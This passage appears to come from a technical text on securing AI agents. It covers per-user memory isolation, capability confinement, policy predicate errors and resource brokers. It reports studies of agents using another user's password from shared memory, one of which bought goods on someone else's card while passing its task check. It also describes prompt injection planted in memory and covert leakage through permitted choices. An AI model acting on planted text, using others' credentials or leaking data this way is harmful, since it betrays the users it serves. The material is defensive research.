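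The firm can buy separate accounts and quotas for each employee, or decide what each service may reveal and declare that as an exception. Separate accounts may still run on the provider's shared machines, where one customer's load can slow another's requests. A claim of noninterference therefore covers only the observations it includes.

SEAgent blocked every attack in its protection tests while completing about as many tasks as an undefended agent. Those results are evidence only about the attacks in the benchmarks. Testing noninterference would require comparing pairs of runs that differ only in what another user did.

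### Separate copies, filters and labels

The most direct way to separate state is to run one instance of the assistant per principal, each with its own memory store and credentials. The process that serves Ben then cannot reach Ana's notes. If a developer forgets to connect something, Ben's assistant lacks data it needs and he reports the problem. The drawback is duplication, and a trusted component still has to send each login to the right instance. The instances also need a separate way to share information common to both employees, such as general notes about suppliers.

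Shared storage is cheaper. All notes go into one database, each with its owner's identifier, and every query must filter for the current user's notes. A query that omits the filter returns other people's notes without any error.

Labels go further by staying with information when the assistant copies or combines it. A summary of one of Ana's notes and one of Ben's gets both labels, and only someone entitled to both sets of data may read it. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a context influenced a model's output, so the safe rule is to give the output every label in the context. After a few rounds of summarising, most of the memory may carry both labels, and neither employee can use it until someone approves a release. Coarser labels avoid some of this work but are less precise. A single label on a whole database, as in SEAgent, cannot distinguish Ana's notes from Ben's.

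*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the MemLeak experiment, in which synthetic users shared a pool of memories and retrieval returned other people's entries. Partitioning the store, filtering it by owner, or checking who owns the retrieved text could each block that disclosure, but they differ in what happens on an access path the developers overlooked.

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found such a path in MemClaw, a memory service in production use. It serves many tenants, meaning customer organisations, whose agents work in groups called fleets. Each memory has a scope that limits it to one agent, one fleet or the whole tenant. The rule for reading is:

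w ∈ r ⇒ auth(a, s, G)

If the result r returned to agent a contains a memory w with scope s, the policy G must entitle a to see w.

MemClaw's gateway derived the agent's identity from its credential and discarded any identity that the client supplied. But when an agent fetched a memory directly by its identifier, the code checked only the agent's tenant. This kept organisations' memories separate from each other but did not enforce the access boundaries within an organisation. At Ana and Ben's firm, this check would have let Ben's agent fetch Ana's notes, because both employees belong to the same tenant. The operator fixed the fault during the study by enforcing the full scope on direct fetches too.

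This was a failure of complete mediation that also broke isolation, because one kind of protected read did not go through the full check. MemClaw treated a memory's identifier almost as if it were a capability. Margalit and colleagues observed no leakage between fleets in separate tests of how new facts spread, so finding no leakage on one path would not have ruled out a gap on another.

### Asana's server

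In 2025, a deployed product failed to keep different organisations' data separate. Asana, which makes project-management software, launched a server on 1 May that let outside AI tools reach its customers' data through the Model Context Protocol. It discovered a bug on 4 June and took the server offline. Asana's notice to customers, quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), warned that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information from your Asana domain" to other users of the server. UpGuard says no outside attack was involved.

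Asana's status updates, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), at first described the interruption as maintenance. They mentioned a bug on 16 June, and the service returned the next day. SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) reports that Asana also reset every connection to the server, so customers had to reconnect manually.

TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* concludes that the platform had been leaking data for a month, but that each user's access scope limited the exposure. The statement it quotes from Asana supports a weaker claim, that information could have reached other customers. It does not establish that anyone saw the information or that the exposure was continuous from the launch.

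The cause is also unclear, because Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error, as Jessica Lyons noted in The Register. The error could have been a caching fault, a missing filter or a mistake in session handling. Resetting every connection is a sensible precaution in any of these cases because it discards the state the old connections had accumulated, but it does not identify the cause. The case therefore does not show which of the three storage designs is safest.

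### Relying on the model to withhold information

A firm could also keep one common memory and tell the model who may know what. *GATEMEM* (2026) is a benchmark for assistants that share memory among several people in hospitals, offices, education and households. It contains 91 long episodes with an average of about 13 people in each. These people add facts, change permissions and ask the assistant to forget things, in ordinary language. In a medical episode, for example, a relative may learn the time of an appointment but not a laboratory result.

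At 2,218 points in these episodes, an authenticated person asks a question. The assistant receives the history, the person's identity and the relevant policy. The benchmark then measures three rates:

- U, the share of legitimate questions it answers completely.
- A, the share of access-control questions on which it leaks protected information or fails to refuse or redact.
- F, the share of questions about deleted information on which it reveals the information or fails to reply that it has no such memory.

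The overall score is U × (1 − A) × (1 − F). An assistant with U = 0.9, A = 0.2 and F = 0.1 would score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. An assistant that refuses everything scores zero because it answers no legitimate questions.

No combination of method and model did well on all three measures. Putting the whole history into the prompt often gave the best overall score but used many tokens. Systems that retrieved selected memories could use fewer tokens, but they still disclosed protected or deleted information. A language model scores the replies, and A measures more than leakage because it also counts replies that leak nothing but take the wrong kind of action.

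The method that often scored best does not separate state. It puts everyone's facts in the context and relies on the model to withhold the right ones from each answer. That may be good enough for appointment times, but it does not count as isolation in a capability design because it depends on the model's behaviour. The deletion test also checks only behaviour, so an assistant can pass it while copies of the deleted fact remain in a cache or an index.

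### Somebody else's password

Contamination does not require an attacker. *No Attacker Needed*, an earlier study of agents with shared state, concerns ordinary interactions in which one user's information later affects another's work. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, followed one kind of information, passwords, all the way from shared memory to a changed account. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and divided the harm into three events:

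Pr[account changes] = Pr[password reaches the prompt] × Pr[agent uses it, given that it is there] × Pr[account changes, given that the agent uses it]

The formula assumes that the agent can get another user's password only from its prompt, and that only a session logged in as that user can change that user's account. Both assumptions hold in AppWorld, but the second would fail in a system where users share documents.

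So and colleagues put 763 past logins into one store. In their main configuration, retrieval returned another user's password for 84.7% of the apps the tasks required. Across 54 configurations, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only partitioning the store by user prevented this. Yet the agents seldom used the other users' logins they retrieved. One model, DeepSeek Flash, did so in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in three of 60 when they stated the login as a fact about the current user.

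Two conditions made misuse common: the current user's own password was missing, and memory offered a single other password as though it were the user's. So and colleagues created these conditions deliberately in 35 tasks and varied only the wording of the entry. The table gives the range across seven models:

| How memory presented the other user's password | Runs that used it, out of 35 | Runs that changed the other user's account, out of 35 |
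|---|---|---|
| As a record with no owner | 28–33 | 4–15 |
| As a record with the owner's name after it | 0–28 | 0–14 |
| The same, with a warning that some sessions served other people | 0–23 | 0–12 |
| As an account of an earlier session, with no owner | 0–20 | 0–12 |
| As an account of an earlier session that named its owner | 0–1 | 0–1 |

With the ownerless record, Claude Sonnet 5 used the password in 31 of 35 runs and changed the account in 15. The formula gives 1 × 31/35 × 15/31 = 15/35, or about 43%. These rates measure how wording affects the agents under bad conditions, not how often such accidents happen. The last column understates the harm because it does not count reading someone's mail.

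Adding the user's own password beside the other one reduced misuse from 31 runs to one with DeepSeek Flash and from 31 to none with Sonnet. Naming the password's owner in the memory entry about an earlier session also worked, reducing misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to one across both sets of tasks. But much of the misuse returned when the entry named the wrong owner, so the name has to come from the login rather than from the model's guess about whom it was serving. Naming owners also led each model to complete three to five fewer tasks when memory contained only correct passwords.

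Ordinary success tests can miss this failure. In 29 runs by three of the models, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's account. In one of those runs, it bought the requested earbuds with that person's saved card. Only an audit of that person's account revealed the purchase.

So and colleagues regard the wording as a second layer behind access control. A capability design would keep passwords out of memory and store them with a broker, such as the one in CapSeal. The broker would choose the credential from the authenticated user's set, so the model could not pick Norman's password while working for Denise.

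### The dispute over confining capabilities

A password in a shared memory is a right in the form of data, because anyone who reads it can use it. Earl Boebert argued in 1984 that capabilities had a similar weakness. He considered a rule for military computers under which a program that handles secret data may read public data but may never write to it, so that secrets cannot escape. On a simple capability machine, the rule fails as follows:

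1. The public program holds a capability to read and write a public segment of memory.
2. It stores a copy of that capability in the segment itself.
3. The secret program, which may read the segment, fetches the capability.
4. The secret program can now write to the segment, and secret data can flow out.

Boebert concluded that an unmodified capability machine could not enforce the rule. Many people took this as a general limit on capability systems. If they were right, such systems would be a poor basis for keeping Ana's and Ben's sessions apart.

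Mark Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro replied in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that the argument depends on its third step, in which permission to read data is enough to acquire a capability. In the systems they defend, data and capabilities are distinct, and a program can receive a capability only over a connection that carries capabilities. If the two programs share only a data channel, the public program can send a description of its capability but not the capability itself.

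EROS, a capability operating system, blocks the third step in another way, using a restricted kind of capability called "weak". Any capability that a program fetches through a weak one becomes read-only, so the secret program would gain no right to write. Shapiro and Samuel Weber published a proof of the EROS confinement mechanism in 2000. They showed that, in a formal model of such systems, a few checks on a program's initial capabilities are enough to confine it. Trusted code can therefore check those capabilities before starting a new program, without analysing the program itself. The proof covers only the operations in the model, so it does not cover signals sent through timing or shared resources.

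Boebert's argument is sound for the machine he described, but the general conclusion does not follow, so an agent's designer has to work out which kind of machine the agent resembles. Signed tokens like AgentCap's are ordinary data. Ben's session could copy one out of a shared note, and only AgentCap's check on who presents the token would stop the session from using it. A plain password or API key has no such check.

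### Untrusted text in a principal's own memory

Even if Ana's state is completely separate from Ben's, problems remain within her own memory. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isolated but Exposed* that the assistant may pass her private data to an outside tool as part of a call. The gate therefore still has to check what each call contains. Her memory may also hold text from outsiders. For example, a sentence from the altered invoice could stay in her notes for weeks before the model reads it again.

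*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem by dividing the work between two language models. The protected model plans and calls tools, while the quarantined model searches untrusted memory and has no tools. This division resembles Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern of 2023. PerMIT treats only values that the user typed or confirmed as trusted. For any other value, the protected model receives an opaque handle, which refers to the stored value without revealing it.

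Suppose Ana asks the assistant to pay the stationery supplier, and the account number is in an old invoice. The quarantined model finds the number, and the protected model receives a handle and places it in the proposed payment. PerMIT's confirmation gate displays the exact number, its source and Ana's original instruction. If she accepts, the number goes to the payment tool. An attacker's number would appear on the same screen, so Ana would have to recognise that it was wrong.

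Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement. One of them, Action Integrity, states that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value the user confirmed for that tool. A confirmation can be reused and is not tied to an amount, a purpose or a date. Once Ana confirms an account number for the payment tool, the assistant can use it for a second payment of a different sum without asking. Her spending ceiling therefore still needs a separate check.

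Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, in the manner of noninterference. Both start from the same protected state and have the same typed inputs, random choices and schedule, but their untrusted memory may differ in any way. Let DT be the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the user decided, and let Beh be the protected model's operations, tool calls and replies. Then:

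DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

Untrusted text can influence the protected model only through what the gate displays. This guarantee is weaker than strict noninterference, which would forbid any influence and so prevent Ana from using the account number on an invoice.

Both theorems assume that labels correctly record where each value came from, that stored entries never change, and that the display is faithful. Action Integrity also assumes that the user's acceptance is real authorisation, so a careless click satisfies it. Jiang and colleagues checked the single-user proofs in Lean. They also tested the system on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark that plants dormant text in memory for a later session. No attack succeeded when language models made the confirmation decisions, including when the agent checked its own requests. The theorems assume those decisions are good, and this result is evidence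 about whether they are.

PerMIT also has a shared version that deliberately relaxes the separation between users. Once enough users have confirmed an entry for a tool, others can use it without confirming it themselves, so other people's decisions affect what the assistant does for Ana. The protection against planted entries is then probabilistic and depends on how many identities an attacker controls and how accurately honest users judge what they confirm. In a test with up to 90 agents solving customer-service tasks, none of the planted entries reached the shared tier. This level of protection may be acceptable for tips on repairing a phone connection, but the firm would do better to keep its own list for suppliers' bank accounts.

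## Writing access predicates that permit only what was meant

Protecting the supplier list from tampering helps Ana only if the gate applies the right rule to it. In an earlier trace, she meant to limit the total to 500 euros, but the rule compared each payment with that limit, so her session spent 720 euros through a gate that worked as designed. A rule that misstates her intention needs rewriting. A well-stated rule can also give a wrong answer if the gate has a false description of the request, in which case the gate needs better evidence. A rule that was right when it was written can become wrong when the firm or its suppliers change, and then it has to be reconsidered.

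### Allowing too much and refusing too much

Take one moment in Ana's session. Let M be the set of requests that fall within what she has granted, and let A be the set of requests that the gate would allow. Writing X \ Y for the members of X that are not in Y:

over-permission = A \ M

over-restriction = M \ A

The correctness premise of the earlier proof requires A \ M to be empty whenever the records are accurate. It places no condition on M \ A, so a gate that refuses everything satisfies the guarantee.

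Suppose Ana's session has paid out 180 euros, and a new colleague called Anabel has just received her own invoice folder. Ana's rules, as written, let the assistant read any file whose path begins with the text "/invoices/ana", send mail within the firm, and pay listed suppliers as long as the total stays below 500 euros. Ana meant to allow a total of exactly 500 as well. Each request in the table is separate and starts from the 180 euros already paid.

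| Request | What it asks for | Within Ana's grant? | Gate's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read /invoices/ana/june.pdf | yes | allow |
| 2 | Read /invoices/anabel/june.pdf | no | allow |
| 3 | Email Ana's invoices to an outside address | no | deny |
| 4 | Pay the stationery supplier 240 euros, for a total of 420 | yes | allow |
| 5 | Pay a listed printer 320 euros, for a total of 500 | yes | deny |
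| 6 | Pay 240 euros to an unlisted account | no | deny |

Here A = {1, 2, 4} and M = {1, 4, 5}, so the over-permission is {2} and the over-restriction is {5}. The first comes from a missing slash after "ana", and the second from "<" in place of "≤".

The gate decides four of the six requests correctly, but that fraction is a poor measure of safety because an attacker chooses which request to make. Wrongly refusing a request is also easier to discover than wrongly allowing one, because Ana will complain when the printer's bill goes unpaid, but nobody will complain that the assistant can read Anabel's invoices.

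### Comparing paths

Request 2 succeeds because "/invoices/anabel" begins with the same characters as "/invoices/ana". A path is a sequence of folder names, and the rule treats it as a string of letters. The correct comparison has three steps:

1. Resolve the path to the file's real location, following any links and any steps up to a parent folder.
2. Split that location into names, here "invoices", "anabel" and "june.pdf".
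3. Allow the request only if the first names are exactly "invoices" and "ana".

The second name differs, so the gate denies access. A text comparison gives the same answer if it accepts only "/invoices/ana" itself and paths that begin with "/invoices/ana/", including the final slash. The comparison must still use the resolved location, because the text of a path that goes through a link doesn't show where the file actually is.

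Anthropic's Filesystem server, which gives agents access to chosen folders through the Model Context Protocol, had this flaw. According to a 2025 advisory (CVE-2025-53110), the server could allow access to unintended files when the start of their path matched an allowed directory. An update fixed the flaw.

The same mistake is easy to make with wildcards. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) gives the example of a language model writing a policy to let developers read project files. The model writes "project-*" instead of the correct pattern, "project-data/*". The shorter pattern matches everything whose name starts with "project-".

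A capability of the kind Dennis and Van Horn designed avoids the text comparison. If the gate holds a reference to Ana's folder itself and looks up files inside it, it has no text for "anabel" to match.

### The same answer every time

Many gates have to allow or deny tools that strangers wrote, and a tool's description may leave out what its code does. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) collects four levels of evidence about each tool: its description, the system calls it makes, its effects in a mock run, and its source code. It then applies rules written in a logic language, in which the same facts always lead to the same verdict. One rule denies any tool that can both run shell commands and reach the network.

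The test of these rules covered 16 tools, half of them malicious variants that kept the harmless originals' descriptions. The best result, which used the first three levels of evidence, was 88% accuracy, or 14 correct verdicts. Its F1 score for denials was 0.86, which is consistent with the rules missing two malicious tools and blocking no harmless ones. Adding the source code exposed more risky behaviour, but the rules then blocked more harmless tools with wide abilities. A recorded network connection may be ordinary use of an online service or a leak, and a deterministic rule cannot separate the two cases unless the facts it uses differ between them.

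Ravindran and Deochake also tested 20 scenarios in which a gate had to judge calls in the context of a task. Given the full facts and instructions, the logic rules, a conventional scoring program and a language model all classified every scenario correctly. Results were much worse without the rules about combinations of calls. In this small test, the content of the rules mattered more than whether a program or a model applied them. Prompt injection is still the reason to keep a model out of the gate, and these scenarios do little to test it.

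### A cheap machine with an administrator's credentials

The gap between description and fact is widest when an agent acquires something new. Zhu and Wang consider a task that permits an agent to spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The price is within the limit, the payment and order are valid, and the delivery receipt matches, but the machine arrives with an administrator credential and can affect systems outside its own network. The limit was right and every check on the purchase applied it correctly, but none of them covered what the provider had actually delivered.

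Checking the order more carefully would not help. Suppose a harmless machine and an administrator's machine would leave identical transaction records, z. A rule based only on z must either allow both, which over-permits, or refuse both, which over-restricts. The gate therefore needs evidence about the delivered machine, or a reliable upper limit on what the provider could have delivered.

Zhu and Wang's design separates obtaining a resource from being able to use it:

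1. **Propose.** The agent asks for a particular kind of resource, and a trusted broker checks the request against the task's grant.
2. **Reserve.** The broker sets aside the money or quota.
3. **Dispatch.** The broker sends the order with a key that stays the same if it has to retry, so a retry cannot create a second purchase.
4. **Quarantine.** Whatever arrives goes into a vault that the agent cannot reach.
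5. **Resolve.** A trusted component asks the provider for the resource's real settings, such as its role, network access and expiry, and works out what the resource can do.
6. **Activate.** The gate decides whether the agent may have those abilities in addition to everything it already holds. If so, it repeats the checks on current information in a single transaction and gives the agent a handle, never the credential itself.

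For the 20-dollar machine, step 5 detects the administrator role and step 6 refuses, so the agent never gets that authority, although it may have spent the money.

The gate has to examine everything the agent holds together, because two abilities that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. A grant might let an agent read sensitive data or publish on the internet, but not both. A rule that checks each new resource alone would approve one and then the other. A budget check can also miss violations. If the grant allows one helper agent and four accounts each sign up for a free one, the limit on helpers is broken, but the budget check doesn't catch it because the total cost is zero.

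#### Settings that the provider does not report

Sometimes the provider's answer is incomplete. For each missing setting f, Zhu and Wang require an upper bound, ub, that holds in every situation z′ consistent with the evidence z:

value_f(z′) ≤ ub_f(z) for every such z′

If the provider doesn't report whether a machine can reach the internet, the broker assumes that it can, so only tasks that permit internet access can use the machine. If no sound bound exists for a setting that matters, the machine stays in quarantine.

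This makes the predicate too strict when information is missing, which is safer than making it too permissive. It works only for listed settings, because a setting that nobody thought of gets neither a value nor a bound. Zhu and Wang assume that the list is complete.

#### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang built 60 test cases across five kinds of resource: paid services, usage quotas, computers, credentials and new agents. The system accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, 25 of them at activation. For comparison, they wrote six simple rules that each used only information such as the price, the order or the requested permissions. All six rules accepted all 60 cases, because the researchers had constructed every case to satisfy them. The comparison therefore illustrates the argument about z but does not measure how real payment systems perform.

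A more realistic test connected parts of two coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, to a broker that started containers on one computer. Both legitimate runs finished, and none of the 16 unsafe runs produced an unauthorised request to start a container. No language model chose the actions, and the test did not involve a cloud provider.

In a separate audit, Zhu and Wang looked for 39 items of information needed for activation in 32 published units from payment, commerce and agent protocols and an agent benchmark. They found nothing for 1,230 of the 1,248 combinations of item and unit. A deployment would therefore need someone to write and maintain a resolver for each provider, and the tests do not show how often such resolvers would be right.

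### What nobody can check in advance

If an agent can acquire resources, some sequence of permitted steps could grant a right that nobody intended. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in 1976 that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether such a sequence exists.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman represented permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands check some cells and then change the table. For example, a command might let a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it. Commands can also create new rows and columns without limit, so the table can serve as the memory of an arbitrary computer program. Commands can then be written to put a certain right in a certain cell only if that program stops. Predicting whether the right can ever appear there would therefore require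 predicting whether an arbitrary program stops, the same obstacle that David and colleagues met when they considered inspecting tools in advance. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that an algorithm can answer the question for simpler systems in which each command makes only one change to the table.

Zhu and Wang cite this result. Like David and colleagues' monitor, their gate avoids the undecidable question by checking one step at a time rather than trying to predict every future. They limit the agent to a fixed list of ways to turn one resource into another, require every check to finish, and examine everything the agent holds before each activation.

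Ana's own rules are much simpler, since none of her capabilities lets the assistant create or pass on permissions. The difficulty with her rules is that no file contains M, the set of requests she meant to permit.

### Rules that go out of date

Ana's assistant is allowed to send mail only within the firm, and the gate enforces this by checking that the recipient's address belongs to the firm's domain. This check is correct until the firm gives an outside auditor a mailbox on that domain. The assistant can then send Ana's invoices to an outsider, even though nobody has edited the rule.

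Refunds cause a less obvious version of the problem. Suppose a task allows one active credential, and the gate counts only unrefunded purchases. The agent buys a credential, obtains a refund and buys another. If the provider never cancelled the first credential, the agent now holds two. Zhu and Wang's system keeps counting a refunded credential until the provider confirms that nobody can use it.

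Their system also uses version numbers, as SecureClaw does, to cancel approvals that rest on old information. In one container test, the settings changed after inspection. The broker inspected the container again before starting it and refused to start it. Version numbers help only with changes that reach the records they cover, and the auditor's new mailbox might not appear in those records. An expiry date on the mail capability would at least make somebody reconsider the rule.

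### Who writes the rules when each task is new

The firm can work out Ana's standing permissions once, but her tasks change all day, and each needs only a small part of those permissions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with Android apps, which do a fixed set of things. An app's developer can list the permissions it needs, and others can inspect the code to check whether the list is reasonable. An agent has no such fixed program, because it receives a sentence and works out its steps as it runs.

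In their example, a user tells an agent that controls a web browser to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". (GitLab is a website where programmers share code and discuss problems.) They suggest that the agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but not access anything else on GitLab or in the user's browser session.

Even this careful rule permits more than the user requested. It lets the agent post any text in the comment box, though the user wanted only a short message that the work was finished. A tighter rule would need a way to determine which sentences mean that the work is finished.

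The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The new task needs permission to read, and the permission to comment should end. The system could clear the agent's memory and derive a new rule from the new request alone, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned. If it keeps the memory, it has to write the new rule while the context still contains text from the issue page, which an attacker may have written.

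A narrow rule can also block access that the summary needs. If issue 745 depends on another issue, a good summary may need both, but the user mentioned only one. The agent discovers the second from a link on the page, which may be useful or may have been planted by an attacker. Christodorescu and colleagues leave this as an open research problem, and propose policy languages simple enough for a program to work out how each new rule changes the agent's total permissions.

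### Rules that a model writes

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, measured how well a language model translates English statements about who may do what into Rego, a language that many companies use for access rules. In the baseline, they gave Claude a single prompt for each of 372 statements. Claude returned code for only 77 of them, and 15.3% of the 372 ended up with a policy that passed every automatic check.

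The more worrying mistakes were in policies that looked finished. Some of those 77 contained an explicit prohibition, an ownership condition ("their own records") or a status condition ("pending" orders). The last column gives the results of Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's own method.

| What the policy needed | Policies | Correct with one prompt | Error rate with one prompt | Correct with their method |
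|---|---|---|---|---|
| An active rule to deny the action | 8 | 3 | 62.5% | 7 |
| An ownership condition | 5 | 2 | 60% | 5 |
| A status condition | 9 | 5 | 44% | 9 |

These percentages come from very few policies, so they show that the mistakes occur, but only roughly how often. The mistakes also differ in their effects. If a rule meant to let patients read their own records omits the ownership condition, every patient can read everyone's. A missing prohibition may do no harm at first, because the generated code refuses by default. But if the firm combines that code with another rule that permits the action, nothing overrides the permission.

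Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's method divides the translation into stages. The model first extracts the decision, the person, the action, the resource, any condition and the purpose. A program compares these with the organisation's list of valid names, and the model writes the code from the result. Other programs then compile the code and check its style, and the model gets up to three attempts to fix any problems they find. Two more checks search the original sentence for phrases such as "their own" or "pending" and report an error if the code has no matching condition. The method produced a policy that passed every check for 50.3% of the 372 statements. By Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's own count, one of the eight prohibitions was still wrong, although they write that the security failures fell to zero.

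The automatic tests are weaker evidence than they appear. The system derives them from the same extracted parts as the code, so if the model misreads the sentence, the code and its tests can share the mistake. The system also adjusts the tests to fit the code. When a request that should fail satisfies every condition for permission, the system alters the request until the rule refuses it. This is meant to repair badly chosen tests, but the original request may have exposed a rule that permits too much. The system also adds missing details to requests that should succeed, which can hide a condition nobody asked for. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy state that passing the tests does not establish that a policy means the same as the sentence, and they plan to generate tests independently.

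### Searching for a counterexample

Tests try a few requests, while a solver can consider every request that its model can express. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, use a solver called Z3, which takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. ActGov describes each proposed action with a fixed set of fields, such as whether it sends data outside and where its arguments came from. A language model drafts rules over these fields from descriptions of the tools, ordinary tasks and known attacks. For each safety property that somebody has stated in advance, Z3 then looks for a description r and a decision v that satisfy:

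r is possible, the rules give decision v for r, and v violates the property

If Z3 finds such a case, the model revises the rules. If Z3 proves that none exists for any stated property, an administrator reviews the rules, and the system then freezes them for use.

Whether this kind of search exposes the fault in Ana's spending rule, which allows any payment of up to 500 euros, depends on the property being checked. If the property is "the total never exceeds 500 euros", a solver could return an earlier total of 480 euros and a new payment of 240, which the rule allows even though it brings the total to 720. The rule's author would see the mistake and correct it. But if the property is "no single payment exceeds 500 euros", the solver proves that the rule satisfies it, and the rule still allows overspending. The person who misunderstood Ana when writing the rule may misunderstand her in the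 same way when stating the property.

Searching over all descriptions also doesn't check whether a description is true. Some of ActGov's fields require understanding language, so a model fills them in while the agent runs. If that model labels an attacker's account number as supplied by Ana, a rule that Z3 has verified can approve the payment. Restricting the model to a few possible labels limits what an attacker can make it produce, but the attacker may need only one wrong label.

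#### The price in unfinished work

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on two benchmarks, AgentDyn and AgentDojo, with rules developed on half of each benchmark's attack cases. They also tried the rules from each benchmark on the other. These are the results with the model DeepSeek-v4-pro:

| Rules in use | AgentDyn tasks completed, no attack | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded |
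|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| Built on the same benchmark | 60.0% | 0.7% | 75.5% | 0% |
| Built on the other benchmark | 10.0% | 0% | 22.4% | 0% |

On unfamiliar tasks, the rules blocked every attack but also prevented most of the work. The results for familiar tasks may be too favorable, because Zhang and colleagues divided pairs of tasks and attacks between development and testing, so the same user task could appear in both sets. The last row is more relevant to an office whose tasks keep changing.

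Measuring only attack success would have missed this drawback. In a further experiment, three different models each wrote a set of rules for AgentDyn without human review. Attacks succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases with any of the three sets, but the agent completed 53.3% of ordinary tasks with the best set and 28.3% with the worst. The sets were about equally good at avoiding over-permission as the benchmark measures it, but differed greatly in over-restriction.

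### Showing people what a rule permits

A person who approves a rule has to understand it, and the usual notation makes that difficult. Vatsa and colleagues built PolicySummarizer to describe the whole set of requests that a policy allows. It converts the policy into an exact pattern, which a language model then simplifies. The program measures how much the requests covered by the two patterns overlap. If the overlap is below a threshold the user sets, it shows the exact pattern instead.

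The tool can also compare an old policy P with a new one Q by describing P \ Q and Q \ P. These are the same set differences as over-permission and over-restriction, except that both policies are written down. If an edit removed the slash from Ana's rule, the comparison would show that the new version also allows access to Anabel's folder, which is much easier to notice than a missing character.

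In a user study, participants gave correct answers on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change 39% of the time with the raw policy and 93% of the time with the tool. Language models reviewed policies poorly. Given a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed, the reasoning models labelled between 59.1% and 67.9% of the requests correctly. Guessing would get about 50% right.

Vatsa and colleagues are pessimistic about model-written rules. They argue that ordinary software can compile a complete and unambiguous specification without a model, while an ambiguous specification gives no standard for verifying the model's version. This leaves out a useful middle case. Ana may be unable to specify everything she wants, but she can recognise a wrong rule when she sees what it allows, and she can state a few firm limits for a solver to check.

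### Dividing the work

Hand-written rules suit limits that change slowly and do serious damage when they fail, such as the supplier list and Ana's ceiling, because someone who knows the firm has time to think them through. But people cannot write a new rule for every request, so hand-written rules tend to be broad enough to cover all of an employee's tasks. A model can write a narrower rule for each task, but the evidence above suggests that it may omit a condition or refuse work it has not seen before.

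A firm can combine the two so that the model's mistakes only add refusals. Let H be the requests that the hand-written rules allow, D the requests that the model's draft for this task allows, and M what Ana means for this task. The gate allows only requests in both H and D, written H ∩ D. Then:

(H ∩ D) \ M ⊆ H \ M

M \ (H ∩ D) = (M \ H) ∪ (M \ D)

The first line means that adding the draft cannot create an over-permission that the hand-written rules did not already have. If an injected sentence corrupts the draft, H still protects Ana. The second line shows the drawback, which is that the combined gate refuses everything that either set of rules wrongly refuses. This arrangement works only if the draft never widens H, so the draft must not be able to add a supplier or raise a ceiling.

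Ana's approval can recover some of the refused work. If the draft for "pay this week's invoices" leaves out the email to the bookkeeper, the gate can show her the recipient and text and let her decide whether to send it. She knows what she wanted, which no rule-writer does. But she may not recognise a false account number, and if she gets twenty prompts a day, she will probably stop reading them. Her approval should therefore apply only to requests within H. A supplier's new bank account lies outside H, and the bookkeeper should confirm the change with the supplier by phone before anyone can pay into it.

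Refusals can weaken security too. If the assistant fails at four tasks out of ten, Ana will ask for wider permissions or do the work through an account that has no gate. The firm can accept a rule that delays an unusual payment by a day, because money sent to a thief may be impossible to recover. It should be more permissive about actions it can easily undo, such as saving a draft in Ana's own folder.

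## What an agent can still do when all three assumptions hold

If the firm gets mediation, isolation and the access rules right, the assistant causes no unauthorised effect. But it can still make a permitted payment that Ana would regret, and anyone who sees the payment may learn something from it.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes two ways that somebody else's program, which Lampson calls a service, can harm a customer who gives it private data. Even when the operating system prevents all unauthorised access, the service may do its job badly or leak the data to its owner. The customer has the incorrect results as evidence of bad work, but usually has no evidence of a leak.

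### Permitted but wrong

The inflated 320-euro stationery bill, which the gate allowed, is an example of bad work. Ana finds out only if somebody compares the invoice with the order.

A narrower grant would help. If the firm records each purchase order before the invoice arrives, the gate can require the two amounts to match and reject the inflated bill. The gate still can't determine whether the paper arrived, or whether Ana would have withheld payment because half of it was damp.

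Ma and Schmid report similar cases in tests of SecureClaw, where 4 of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded, all through actions that the policy permitted. In three, the attacker chose whom the action concerned, and in the fourth the agent made a permitted kind of change to the wrong object. More detailed rules could have stopped these attacks, but only if someone had foreseen the attacks.

### What a choice can convey

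Lampson sorted the ways a service can leak data into three kinds. It can write to storage that its owner reads later. It can encode data in a legitimate channel, such as the amount on the bill it sends. Or it can use a covert channel, which nobody intended for communication, such as its effect on the computer's speed.

An agent's permitted effects are legitimate channels in this sense. Suppose the assistant has to pick one of eight permitted options, all equally acceptable to Ana, and an outsider can see which one it picks. If the outsider knows what each option stands for, the choice can carry

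log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

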